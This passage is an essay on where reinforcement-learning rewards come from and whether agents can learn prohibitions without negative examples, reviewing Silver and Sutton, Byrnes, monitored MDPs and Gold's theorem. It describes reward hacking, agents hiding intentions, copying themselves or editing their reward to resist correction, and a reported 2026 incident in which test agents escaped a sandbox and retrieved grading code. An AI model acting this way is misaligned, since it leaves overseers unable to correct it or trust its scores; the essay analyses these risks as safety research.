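The "Zero" in AlphaGo Zero refers to the absence of human games, in DeepSeek-R1-Zero to the absence of worked examples, and in Absolute Zero to the absence of human-written problems. AlphaGo Zero comes closest to learning from nothing, because the rules of Go are short and determine the winner of every game. DIAYN had no tasks, but its designers still chose the simulator, the number of skills and the events that end an episode. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's summary of its method, "we simply provide it with the right incentives", which leaves open who knows which incentives are right.

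The stopping point is the easiest of these inputs to overlook. Accuracy under majority voting can rise and then collapse, as He and colleagues found, so two researchers could run the same reward function on the same model and end up with a good policy or a useless one, depending on when they stopped. To choose well, they would have to measure accuracy on questions with known answers, which means using labels to decide when to end training that otherwise used none.

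### When the pretrained model does the steering

The starting model is the hardest item in the table to account for. An untrained network has almost no learned behaviours, so its behaviour after training comes from the reward function and the environment. But a pretrained language model already has many, and reinforcement learning may only make some of them more common.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at mathematics. Rewarding the model only when it matched a particular wrong answer raised its score by 24.1 points, five fewer than rewarding correct answers did. Before training, the model wrote code as part of its reasoning in about 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. After training, it did so in more than 90 per cent. The model was more accurate when it reasoned this way, so anything that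 made it do this more often also improved its score. Shao, Li and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to a detail of the training procedure that favours responses the model was already likely to give.

A random number contains no information about mathematics. The researchers in that experiment held all three powers, since they wrote the reward, generated its inputs and could have changed it at any time. But the useful part of the result came from the pretraining data. The people who wrote that data and the company that selected it had none of the three powers, yet they influenced what the model learned.

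Random rewards did little for other families of models, so most of the evidence concerns one family that already had a useful behaviour. The result still gives designers a reason to be careful about crediting the reward function when a model behaves well after training. The reward may have taught the behaviour, or it may have strengthened something the model already did. One way to find out is to train a model from another family with the same reward.

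Pretraining also affects systems that set their own tasks. Yu and colleagues found that when models generated tasks without seed examples, the tasks reflected each model's pretraining. A model pretrained mostly on mathematics will tend to generate mathematics tasks. So even if a developer leaves the choice of tasks entirely open, the earlier choice of pretraining text largely determines what they are.

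### Rewards from events

Silver and Sutton want the reward function to take its inputs from events instead of human judges. They call a reward grounded if it measures the consequences of an action in the environment. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe before anyone bakes it is prejudging. People can still take part, as long as they report on outcomes. Silver and Sutton compare this with a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience.

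Their argument starts from the claim that prejudgement caps performance. They argue in part that a system trained on human thought may inherit human mistakes. Five thousand years ago it might have explained physical events by spirits, and three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by testing ideas against the world. But these examples are all about how the world works. A robot can find out by experiment whether a vase breaks when it falls, but an experiment can show it that the vase should stay whole only if what it measures includes someone who cares about the vase.

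Silver and Sutton then argue that the world is full of quantities that could serve as rewards, such as costs, crop yields, exam results, profits and energy consumption. A health assistant could earn reward for its user's sleep and resting heart rate, a language tutor for exam results, and a scientific agent for the measured strength of a new material. Such signals are indeed plentiful, but many depend on human judgement. People write and mark exams, so a designer who uses exam results as a reward gives those people some control over the reward's inputs, probably without those people knowing.

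Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable agent can game any of these signals. If the reward is the step count on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent could steal money to pay for better tutors, or bribe the examiner.

These thought experiments involve agents far more capable than a fitness app, but milder cases have already happened. In *CompassPlay*, the proposer earned high rewards for copying theorems and changing the names, even though the proof checker was working correctly.

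### Letting a network choose the signals

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent maximising one fixed quantity would not be a general assistant that people could steer. They propose making the reward function itself a neural network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a number. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or return exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The network would then be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction.

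They describe this as optimisation on two levels, one inside the other. In symbols, it could look like this:

$$w^{*}=\arg\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_w}\left[U(\tau)\right]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t r_w(x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent and its sensors record at step $t$, $r_w$ is the reward network with adjustable parameters $w$, $\pi_w$ is the policy that gets the most reward from that network, and $U$ is the user's satisfaction with the resulting behaviour. The agent may train on thousands of sensor readings for each opinion the user gives, so a small amount of human data could support a large amount of learning.

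Suppose the network gives half a point per thousand steps and one point per hour of sleep. A day with 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep earns 4 + 7 = 11. The same day might register 40,000 steps and earn 27 if the tracker is on a paint shaker. If the user notices and complains, the network can lower the weight on steps to zero. Sleep is then the only source of reward, and Byrnes points out that a sleep measurement may also count sleep that the agent induced with drugs. Being able to change the reward also helps little if the user can't see what the agent did to earn it. A user who sees only the tracker's weekly graph may be pleased with 40,000 steps a day, and the satisfaction rating then reinforces the error.

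Byrnes objects more generally to the two-level design. He imagines a reward network that weighs a hundred real-world measurements, and argues that every possible weighting would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. If so, the upper level is searching a "100-dimensional snake pit" and cannot find a safe weighting, however cleverly it chooses.

This follows if every weighting is dangerous, but Byrnes supports that claim with examples, not a proof. Combining signals can make gaming harder. A tracker on a paint shaker would record 40,000 steps alongside a resting pulse, and a network that takes both as input could learn to discount that combination. A more capable agent could fake the pulse as well, so the defence may work only against weaker agents, and nobody has shown how capable an agent must be to defeat it.

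Silver and Sutton also expect an agent to recognise when it is causing concern or distress, and to change its behaviour. Byrnes replies that observing people gives an agent facts but not motives. In his example, an observer sees a man called Ahmed queue and come away with ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wanted and how to get it, but has no reason to join the queue without already liking ice cream. Most people do pick up a motive from watching others, because they have an innate drive to fit in, especially with those they admire. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such drive unless its reward function creates one. The robot could learn to predict very accurately that its owner will be upset about the vase, but this knowledge alone would not make it more careful.

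Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, a user's distress affects the reward network through the user's feedback, so the agent has a reason to avoid causing it. But the agent can also game this feedback. A robot that loses reward when its owner looks upset gets the same reward whether it leaves the vase alone or breaks it and pushes the shards under the sofa before the owner comes home.

Byrnes treats language models as a partial exception. During pretraining, a model learns to write as people do by seeing their writing, with no reward for doing so. He therefore takes a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence of how it will behave, with caveats for unusual situations and for heavy reinforcement learning afterwards. He would not count apparent kindness as evidence in an agent that learned everything from grounded rewards.

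### Correcting mistakes over time

Finally, Silver and Sutton argue that the reward doesn't have to be right at the start. People revise the goals they set for one another when somebody games the system, and a reward function could adapt the same way. An agent told to make paperclips would worry people long before it used up the Earth's resources, and their concern would change its reward. Silver and Sutton concede that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that abandoning human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

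Byrnes agrees that developers can correct bad behaviour today. They train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent scored points by driving its boat in circles, and a designer could fix that by adding waypoints along the course. He expects this approach to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems.

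Correction stops working, in his view, once an agent plans well enough to foresee it. If its programmers are likely to switch it off or edit it, a good planner will prepare for that as it would for any other obstacle to its goal. The agent could hide its intentions while people are watching, gather resources, or copy itself to computers they don't control.

This could happen even with a well-chosen reward. The agents Byrnes has in mind evaluate plans with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. The actual reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action was to escape or to edit the reward function. He compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug, even though it would feel rewarding, because they foresee the addiction and don't want it. Some addicts take medicine that blocks the pleasure, in effect changing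 their own reward function to match their plans. This is sensible for a person, but it would be a serious problem for a programmer who relies on the reward function to control an agent.

In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that an agent which received people's distress signals would change course as soon as its paperclips began to bother them, but he also said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". He and Sutton mention the slowness of the physical world as another safeguard, since a new drug still needs trials however quickly an AI designs it. This gives people time to react in medicine or robotics, but much less in software, where an agent can take thousands of actions in a day.

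A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway, because agents that cheat never become very capable. Byrnes expected companies to fix the visible cheating of current models by ordinary means, but doubted that this would reveal much about agents that learn mainly through reinforcement. Another idea is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, so that agents gain nothing from elaborate schemes. Byrnes thought this could reduce the danger, but only by giving up long-term planning, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

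An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence on whether agents interfere with their graders. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how an AI agent left a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual restrictions to see what its models could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluator METR in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In a statement quoted in *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026), OpenAI reported that five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on the company's own research computers.

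These agents were language models taking a test, so the incident doesn't show how an agent trained from scratch would behave. Looking for the grader is also different from resisting correction. But Silver and Sutton's fourth step relies on the assumption that humans control the machinery for scoring an agent by default, and the incident undermines that assumption. Byrnes's argument depends on agents that make long-term plans and understand their programmers well. Silver and Sutton are trying to build agents that make long-term plans, and they describe no way to keep correction working as the planning improves.

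### Whose reward is curiosity?

An intrinsic reward such as curiosity is computed from the learner's own prediction errors, and there may be no user to please, but something outside the learner can still determine how the reward is computed. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) examined the origin of rewards in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, taking evolution as their model. Animals compute pleasure and pain in their own brains, but evolution shaped how their brains do this, because some pleasures led to more offspring than others.

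They turned this into a definition. Let $F(h)$ be the fitness of a life history $h$, meaning how well that life went by some outside standard. The best reward function for an agent is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it:

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim A(r),M}\left[F(h)\right]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $M$ is an environment the agent might be placed in, and $A(r)$ is the agent learning with reward $r$. The agent observes only $r$, never $F$, and the two can differ.

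In one simulation by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent lived in a small grid with two boxes. Only eating counted towards fitness, and in one condition the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. The researchers searched through many reward functions and found that the best ones also rewarded opening boxes. An agent with such a reward opened empty boxes for half its life, which looks like play, and was well practised by the time food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

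On this account, the agent computes its own curiosity reward, but whoever or whatever selected curiosity for its results chose it over other rewards. For the robot in the room, the designer made that choice. The designer wrote the formula and decides whether the outcome is good enough to keep, while the robot supplies the inputs but can't change the rule. Evolution had no intentions and can't be held responsible, whereas a company that builds a robot to seek surprises has made a decision, including about which outcomes count as a successful life for the robot.

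Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) uses the same distinction to criticise *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), which proposed that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and its various abilities. Byrnes argues that this is obviously true of evolution, which produced people, but mostly false of learning within a lifetime, where brains use several training signals at once.

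His main example is a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the notes should get more reward the better the song sounds. But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and practice matters most when it sings badly. So the part that makes this decision should get more reward for practising the worse the song sounds. A single reward signal can't do both, so the two parts evolved to receive separate signals.

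Another example, from Byrnes, shows why a learner shouldn't control everything that feeds its reward. He imagines a man called Ned, whose whole brain adjusts itself to make bad experiences less likely. Ned goes camping and wakes up to a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is useful. He is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears a scuttling sound, and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. All three changes reduce the number of frightening spiders he experiences. Byrnes argues that preventing the last two changes requires the parts that perceive the world and calculate the reward to learn from something other than the reward. A language model that trains as both learner and judge has no such separation, so the judge can become more lenient, as in *Soft-SVeRL*.

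Sutton wants the agent to do more of the work of deciding what it learns. In an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he said that babies move on from a toy when it no longer teaches them anything, and that he would likewise give agents an internal reward for learning progress (Jin, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). In a separate talk, he called for handing the power to define subproblems entirely to the agent (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).

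Sutton's design for this is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". According to the abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture*, the agent constructs features, which are patterns in what it observes, and poses a subtask based on each one. Hu explains that the agent learns a skill for producing each relevant feature. The overall reward still comes from outside, but the agent sets the rewards it practises on. If the robot came to represent "vase lying on its side" as a feature, achieving that state could become one of its subtasks, even if the overall reward had nothing to do with vases.

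### Who holds these powers in 2026

Laboratories usually decide what their models are rewarded for, where the inputs come from and when to change the reward rule. Brinsa, a consultant, argues that authority over what counts as success is accumulating in a handful of private companies, largely out of public view. This fits the systems described so far, since a small research team chose each one's reward function. But other parties also influence the signal at several points.

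One group that sets the training signal is the builders of training environments, which combine a simulated workplace, tasks to do in it and a way to score the results. Ooak Data says it gets documents, communications and software tools from real companies, changes the names, dates and confidential content but keeps the structure, and then generates environments with expert-level tasks. The office workers whose messages end up in such an environment supply some of the raw material for the training signal, but no one has to ask them what good work looks like. If they routinely skipped a safety check, a simulation that accurately reflects their records could make skipping it look normal.

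Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, considers this human involvement a bottleneck. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he said that people decide whether synthetic data is good or bad, and that if all the engineers at the large AI companies went on holiday, nobody would be there to generate it. Developers of self-driving cars build a simulator, notice where it differs from real roads and fix it. Javed would rather let the agent build and fix its own simulator. This would save a great deal of work, but it would also remove the people who decide which differences matter. An agent may have little reason to model a cyclist's fear accurately if only collisions affect its reward.

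Models now set much of the training signal. In SPADE, a language model writes the scoring code for its own environments, and in SIGMA, a model writes the dilemmas and the rubrics. People can still write the overall objective, but models produce too many rules for meeting it for people to read them all.

Users mostly supply inputs, often without noticing. Javed gives the example of the coding tool Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor collected data from many people using its autocomplete model, then updated the model in one batch. No single user could determine what it learned. Javed wants people to be able to teach their own copy something specific without "fight[ing] with 100,000 other people". This would give individuals, including those with bad intentions, a power that companies now hold.

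Silver and Sutton, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, now have companies of their own. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which Kahn reports was valued at $5 billion in April 2026, wants to do without pretraining. Its aim, according to The Decoder, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, describe an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". Whoever builds that world decides which actions have consequences and what those consequences are. Huang and Lin don't say what the agent will be rewarded for, and they don't discuss safety.

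Byrnes notes that Silver supports making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but complains that Silver's proposals don't reflect it. Leaving out pretraining would avoid the problem of spurious rewards, because there would be no inherited habits to confuse with learning. But it would make Byrnes's complaint more serious, because the reward and the environment would have to supply whatever a language model absorbs from people about how to treat one another.

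Sutton left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's start-up, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed. The Next Web describes their goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Their first research post is about how a network should divide credit among its parameters when its experience is full of noise, and it leaves open what the training signal should be.

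The following comments by Sutton on safety don't address how to choose a reward. He told Jin that openness about advanced research reduces the risk of misuse, but that some core technology would need patent protection in the short term. When the Sequoia hosts asked whether humans would become irrelevant, he said he didn't think so at all and that the world would become more interesting for them. Byrnes quotes an earlier talk in which Sutton suggested that people who fear AI systems may be projecting their distrust of outsiders onto something that doesn't exist yet.

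Oak Lab's commitment to continual learning would also change who can correct a system. Sutton said in the podcast that people keep a language model's knowledge correct by training it further, checking the result and freezing it. An agent that never stops learning has no final version to check. Its developer could test it at release, but after that its behaviour would depend on what it experienced in someone's house or office, and on whether anyone there was watching it.

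Sutton's non-profit institute, Openmind, is working with a company in Beijing on a "robot kindergarten", where robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error can learn basic skills. He told Jin that the vision is to treat robots as individuals with the potential to grow, and to nurture them until they can join human society and serve it. People raising a child constantly signal what not to do, so raising robots this way may be a more promising source of norms than a list of measurable quantities. So far, though, the engineering he describes is about making the robots hard to break, which would let one survive a fall down the stairwell and learn from it but would not keep it from breaking the vase.

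## What counts as bad behaviour, and what can be learned without negative examples

A sturdy robot can learn about stairs by falling down them, but whether it can learn about the vase by breaking it depends on why breaking the vase is bad. A behaviour can be bad in at least five senses: it can earn low reward, break a constraint, cause a side effect, hack the reward or violate a social norm. The table gives an example of each for a robot that earns 1 point whenever it pushes a box against the wall.

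| Kind of bad behaviour | Case in the robot's room | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward | It walks in circles all day | 0 |
| Breach of a constraint | The owner has ruled out the strip beside the stairwell, but the robot takes a box that way and doesn't fall | 1 |
| Side effect | It pushes a box through the vase | 1 |
| Reward hacking | It pulls a box away from the wall and pushes it back, all day | 1 per push |
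| Breach of a social norm | It pushes a box across the owner's prayer mat, leaving no mark | 1 |

Walking in circles receives the least reward and reward hacking the most, though most owners would mind walking in circles least. The other three receive the same reward as doing the job properly, so the reward gives no sign that anything went wrong. Recognising each of them requires different information: the owner's list of limits, the state of the room beforehand, or what a prayer mat means to the person who kneels on it. One act can also be bad in several ways. Breaking the vase is a side effect, and it also breaches a constraint if the owner has forbidden it.

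### Why zero reward is not a prohibition

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a box and 0 for every other step. Breaking a vase on the way earns 0, but so does turning left or crossing the carpet, so a reward of 0 doesn't mark a step as forbidden. Reinforcement learning compares the returns of whole trajectories, and a step that earns nothing becomes more likely if it leads to reward sooner. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot can deliver the box in 10 steps by going through the vase or in 20 by going round it. The returns are $0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$ and $0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$, so training favours going through the vase.

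A score of zero can count as success. If three attempts score −1 and a fourth scores 0, Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each score with the average of −0.75 and makes the fourth attempt more likely.

A reward can also go unobserved and still count. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to see its rewards, but is penalized for doing so. Its best policy is to walk to the goal without pressing the button, because it earns the reward there even if it doesn't see it. Unseen losses count too, since the owner loses the vase whether or not anyone reports it. A program that records a missing report as 0 therefore treats an unchecked outcome as if nothing had gone wrong.

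### Two rooms that produce the same experience

These observations lead to a more general argument about what a self-taught learner can find out:

1. The learner has only its own experience, which consists of its observations, its actions and the training signal.
2. The training signal marks only success at the task.
3. Two worlds can differ only in whether some act is wrong, and these worlds produce the same experience whatever the learner does.
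4. Therefore, no learner can tell the two worlds apart.

Imagine two identical rooms, each with a robot and a vase, whose owners are away for the week. One owner inherited her vase from her grandmother, and the other plans to throw his out on Saturday. Each robot breaks the vase in its room. The shards are the same and both robots earn the same points, so nothing in their experience distinguishes the two cases, and a larger network or more time in the room wouldn't help. If a robot judges breaking the vase to be wrong with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ in the first room and $1-p$ in the second, so it can't be right more than half the time in both.

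*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical version of this problem. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The paper adds a monitor, which either shows the agent its true reward or hides it. For example, the monitor could be a human supervisor. When the supervisor goes home, the task stays the same, and so do the rewards the supervisor would give if present, but the agent no longer receives them. The agent cannot distinguish between worlds that differ only in rewards the monitor never shows.

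*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem solvable if some policy is best in all the indistinguishable worlds, unsolvable if no policy is, and hopeless if every policy is best in at least one of them. So the problem can be solvable even if the robot can't tell which room it is in. If the vase stands in a corner where the robot has no reason to go, avoiding it is best in both rooms. The problem is unsolvable only when avoiding the vase makes the robot's task harder, for example because the vase blocks the short route to the wall.

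Kazemipour and colleagues' answer to unsolvable problems is to assume the worst. In their example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which could be another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. It chooses the gold. In general, it picks the policy

$$\pi_{\downarrow}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M'\in[M]}V^{\pi}_{M'}$$

where $[M]$ is the set of worlds it can't tell apart and $V^{\pi}_{M'}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in world $M'$. The agent may miss the treasure, but it avoids the worst surprise.

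This rule does less to protect the vase than it might seem, because the agent gives up on an action only after trying it often enough to conclude that its reward will stay hidden, and a single try can break the vase. The rule also works only if the agent can see the rewards of some actions. If nobody comments on anything all week, then as far as the robot can tell, pushing a box might be as wrong as breaking a vase, and the worst case is equally bad for both. To be careful with the vase in particular, the robot would need to know something about vases, or have a general measure of how much its actions change the room.

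### Gold's theorem

A learner in a slightly better position sees examples of acceptable behaviour but none of unacceptable behaviour. Theorists first studied this situation for language, where a child hears correct sentences and has to work out which other sentences would be wrong. E. Mark Gold published the best-known result in 1967, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains it without most of the technical detail.

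Gold treats a language as a set of sentences. The learner knows a class of possible languages and receives an endless stream of sentences from one of them, in any order, with every sentence of that language appearing at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the language if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that for some classes, no learner can identify every language in the class. One such class consists of an endless series of languages, each containing all of the previous one plus at least one new sentence, together with the language that combines them all.

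Suppose that a robot watches people walk in an endless corridor with numbered tiles. People may be allowed on tiles 1 to $n$, for some $n$, or on all tiles, and they never step on a forbidden one. Show the robot people on tile 1 until it guesses that only tile 1 is allowed, then add tile 2 until it guesses that the limit is 2, and so on. There are three possible outcomes:

- The robot gets stuck on a guess that is too low. The people keep using the tiles they have already reached, and the robot stays wrong for ever.
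- After seeing, say, tiles 1 to 40, it decides that all tiles are allowed. The people then stay on those 40 tiles for ever. The real limit is 40, and nothing the robot sees will ever contradict its guess.
- It raises its guess every time. Then every tile eventually appears, so all tiles are allowed, but the robot never settles on that answer.

Forbidden tiles never appear in the stream, and neither do allowed tiles that people haven't reached yet, so the robot cannot tell them apart.

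Much of Johnson's paper corrects earlier misreadings of the theorem. Whether a class of languages can be learned depends on how the languages are related, not on how complicated they are. An infinite class of languages that share no sentences is easy to learn, because one sentence identifies the language. The theorem also covers learners that treat the absence of a sentence as evidence that it isn't in the language. A robot could assume that the limit is 40 if nobody goes further in a thousand walks, and it would often be right, but some stream of walks would still lead it to the wrong answer.

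On the other hand, Gold's standard of success is much stricter than everyday learning requires. The learner has to find exactly the right language, whatever order the examples come in, though it has unlimited time. Children have to cope only with normal surroundings, and by one estimate they learn their language from about 4.3 million sentences. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but doesn't make actual calculators less useful. A robot might well learn its owner's rules from ordinary demonstrations. Gold's theorem shows only that examples of good behaviour alone don't guarantee this, however clever the learner is.

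### Finding mistakes with and without labels

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied Gold's framework to false statements by language models. Their detector reads an endless stream of statements from $K$, the set of true statements, and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether $G$, the set of everything the model can produce, lies entirely within $K$. They proved that a detector can do this for exactly those classes of languages that a learner can identify.

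The proof works in both directions. If a learner can identify $K$, the detector can check all possible statements one at a time for one that is in $G$ but not in $K$. Conversely, suppose a detector exists. The stream of true statements eventually rules out every candidate language that lacks one of them. It never rules out a candidate that contains all the true statements plus some false ones, but the detector can, by treating the candidate as a model's output. Eventually, the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the right one.

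To show how oversized candidates survive, Karbasi and colleagues use a class in which each language consists of the multiples of some number. A stream of even numbers never contradicts the guess that all whole numbers are allowed. Detection is possible for this class, although they say it is not. A learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, and this guess stays correct once the smallest number in the language has appeared. Gold's proof requires languages that keep growing towards a larger one, as in the corridor.

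Adding labelled mistakes makes detection always possible in the limit, provided the stream contains every possible statement, each correctly labelled true or false. The detector checks whether the model would produce each false statement in the stream, and raises the alarm if it would. Every false statement the model can produce appears somewhere in the stream, so the detector will eventually reach it.

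This result is limited as a guide to practical training because the detector catches a mistake only once that exact mistake appears on the list. It would approve a robot that breaks vases until the list reached a broken vase. It also cannot determine whether it has processed enough of the list. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a useful detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

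In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) studied learning from less complete labels. Their learner receives examples from an ordinary language and a harmful one, which can overlap, and must produce new sentences that belong to the first but not the second. An ordinary example may later appear as a harmful one, so no example is ever confirmed as safe. They proved that identifying the safe sentences is impossible in general, and that producing them is at least as hard as identification in Gold's sense. Producing them becomes feasible if every possible pair of ordinary and harmful languages leaves infinitely many safe sentences. For a robot, this would mean knowing in advance that there will always be new harmless actions it can take.

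### What changes for an agent that acts

A robot can behave acceptably without knowing every rule in the house. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm that sees only correct sentences can eventually produce only new, correct ones, even when it can't identify the language. However, this reduces the variety of what it produces. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas give the extreme example of a model that never makes a mistake because it outputs only "I am a language model". They showed that for most collections of languages, a large family of language models can't cover the whole language without also making mistakes. With negative examples, a model can cover the whole language and avoid mistakes.

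The equivalent for a robot is to stay well inside the range of behaviour that people have shown it. This is sensible in a house with a vase it could break, but skill discovery rewards the robot for covering as wide a range of behaviour as possible.

A self-taught robot also starts with less information than Gold's learner does. Gold's learner hears only sentences known to be grammatical, whereas the robot's record mixes acceptable and unacceptable acts and doesn't label which are which. A learner that succeeds in the limit can also make any finite number of mistakes first. Wrong guesses about grammar do no harm, but a robot may break the only vase available while it is still learning.

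In other respects the robot is better off than Gold's learner, which can only listen, because it can influence what evidence it gets. It could ask its owner, or work where a supervisor can see it. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm seeks out situations in which it can observe its rewards. The robot can also wait, if nothing urgent depends on the box. Neither asking nor waiting disproves the indistinguishability argument. Asking the owner adds information that the robot is assumed to lack in that argument, and waiting works only when delay does little harm.

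### Prohibitions hidden in demonstrations

A demonstration without mistakes can still contain evidence about what is forbidden. In the earlier example, a person steered the robot past the vase at a metre's distance, and the recording didn't show why the path curved. But if the robot is also given the information that the person wanted the shortest route, it can infer that something was wrong with the straight line.

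*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this inference into an algorithm. The algorithm is given what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance, and which movements are physically possible. It then searches for paths the demonstrator could have taken that would have made this quantity smaller. If the demonstrator was efficient and obeyed all the rules, each of these paths must break at least one rule.

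Suppose three square tiles lie in a row, with the vase on the middle one. The straight path across has length 2, but a person instead steps diagonally to a neighbouring row and back, a path of length $2\sqrt2\approx 2.83$. The outer tiles are safe, since the person stood on them, so the middle one must be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Each cell is either forbidden or allowed, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million, possible forbidden sets before any demonstration. The table shows how many remain after demonstrations. The number of cells visited can be calculated from these counts.

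| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells visited so far | 7 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Sets left, using safe paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Sets left, adding inferred unsafe paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

Each newly visited cell must be allowed, which removes half of the remaining sets. The first demonstration visits seven cells and leaves $2^{18}$, or 262,144, sets. After four demonstrations, eight cells are still unvisited, which leaves $2^8$, or 256. Safe paths alone can never show that one of those eight cells is forbidden, however many the robot sees.

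An inferred unsafe path provides that kind of evidence, because at least one of its cells must be forbidden. If it crosses $k$ unvisited cells, there are $2^k$ ways to mark them as allowed or forbidden, and the path rules out only the one in which all are allowed. With $k=1$, the cell must be forbidden. With $k=2$, three of the four possibilities remain. This is why the numbers in the last row aren't powers of two, and why the final count is 3. Six of the eight unvisited cells must be forbidden, and so must at least one of the other two. This uncertainty remains because no task on this grid has a better path that crosses only one of those two cells.

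The method depends heavily on knowing the demonstrator's aim. If the person curved round the vase to enjoy the sunlight, the robot would infer a rule that doesn't exist. People also rarely take the perfect route, so when Chou and colleagues used human driving in a simulator, they treated an alternative as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the cost of the person's route. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the assumed probability that the alternative was unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0.

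The method also finds only the edges of a forbidden area. Any path to the middle has to cross the edge, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided that path. Chou and colleagues proved that the cells the method can identify with certainty lie within one step of the boundary. A follow-up paper, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019), assumes that forbidden areas have simple shapes, such as boxes, which lets the robot infer the middle. It applies this approach to a robot arm, a flying robot and a pushing task. But some forbidden areas may go undetected because they never affect a demonstration. For example, demonstrators won't take a detour around the vase if it stands on a shelf they never need to pass.

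None of this contradicts the indistinguishability argument. The detour is evidence about the vase because the person who took it knew that the vase mattered. A self-taught robot's detour is evidence only of what the robot's own reward favours.

### Harm that the learner can feel

The argument's third premise fails when an act harms the learner itself. Dangerous stairs and padded ones produce different experiences, so a robot can find out which kind it has. To learn to avoid the dangerous ones, it needs a reward that depends on staying in working order, which its designers have to provide. Burda and colleagues' game-playing agents avoided dying only because dying sent them back to a part of the game they already knew.

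Damage to the robot is also a poor guide to other kinds of harm. Walking on a prayer mat doesn't damage the robot, and carrying medicine upstairs may be right even if it wears out a motor. If the robot learned to avoid vases because the shards cut its feet, it would probably stop avoiding them once someone fitted it with steel feet.

### People who react

If the owner is at home, she may shout when the vase breaks. The two rooms then produce different experiences, and Silver and Sutton's proposal to train on signs of human distress relies on such differences. But the robot still has to work out what a shout means. If it notices that people are quiet when it moves a box and loud when it breaks a vase, it can learn that the two acts differ but not which one is wrong, because a shout could also mean approval.

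*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) analyses a similar problem. A learner sees pairs of examples and knows that exactly one in each pair is correct, but not which one. In the simplest case, the same endless stream of pairs fits two opposite rules, so no learner can choose between them. One labelled example is enough to show which rule is correct, and a single clear "no" could do the same for the robot.

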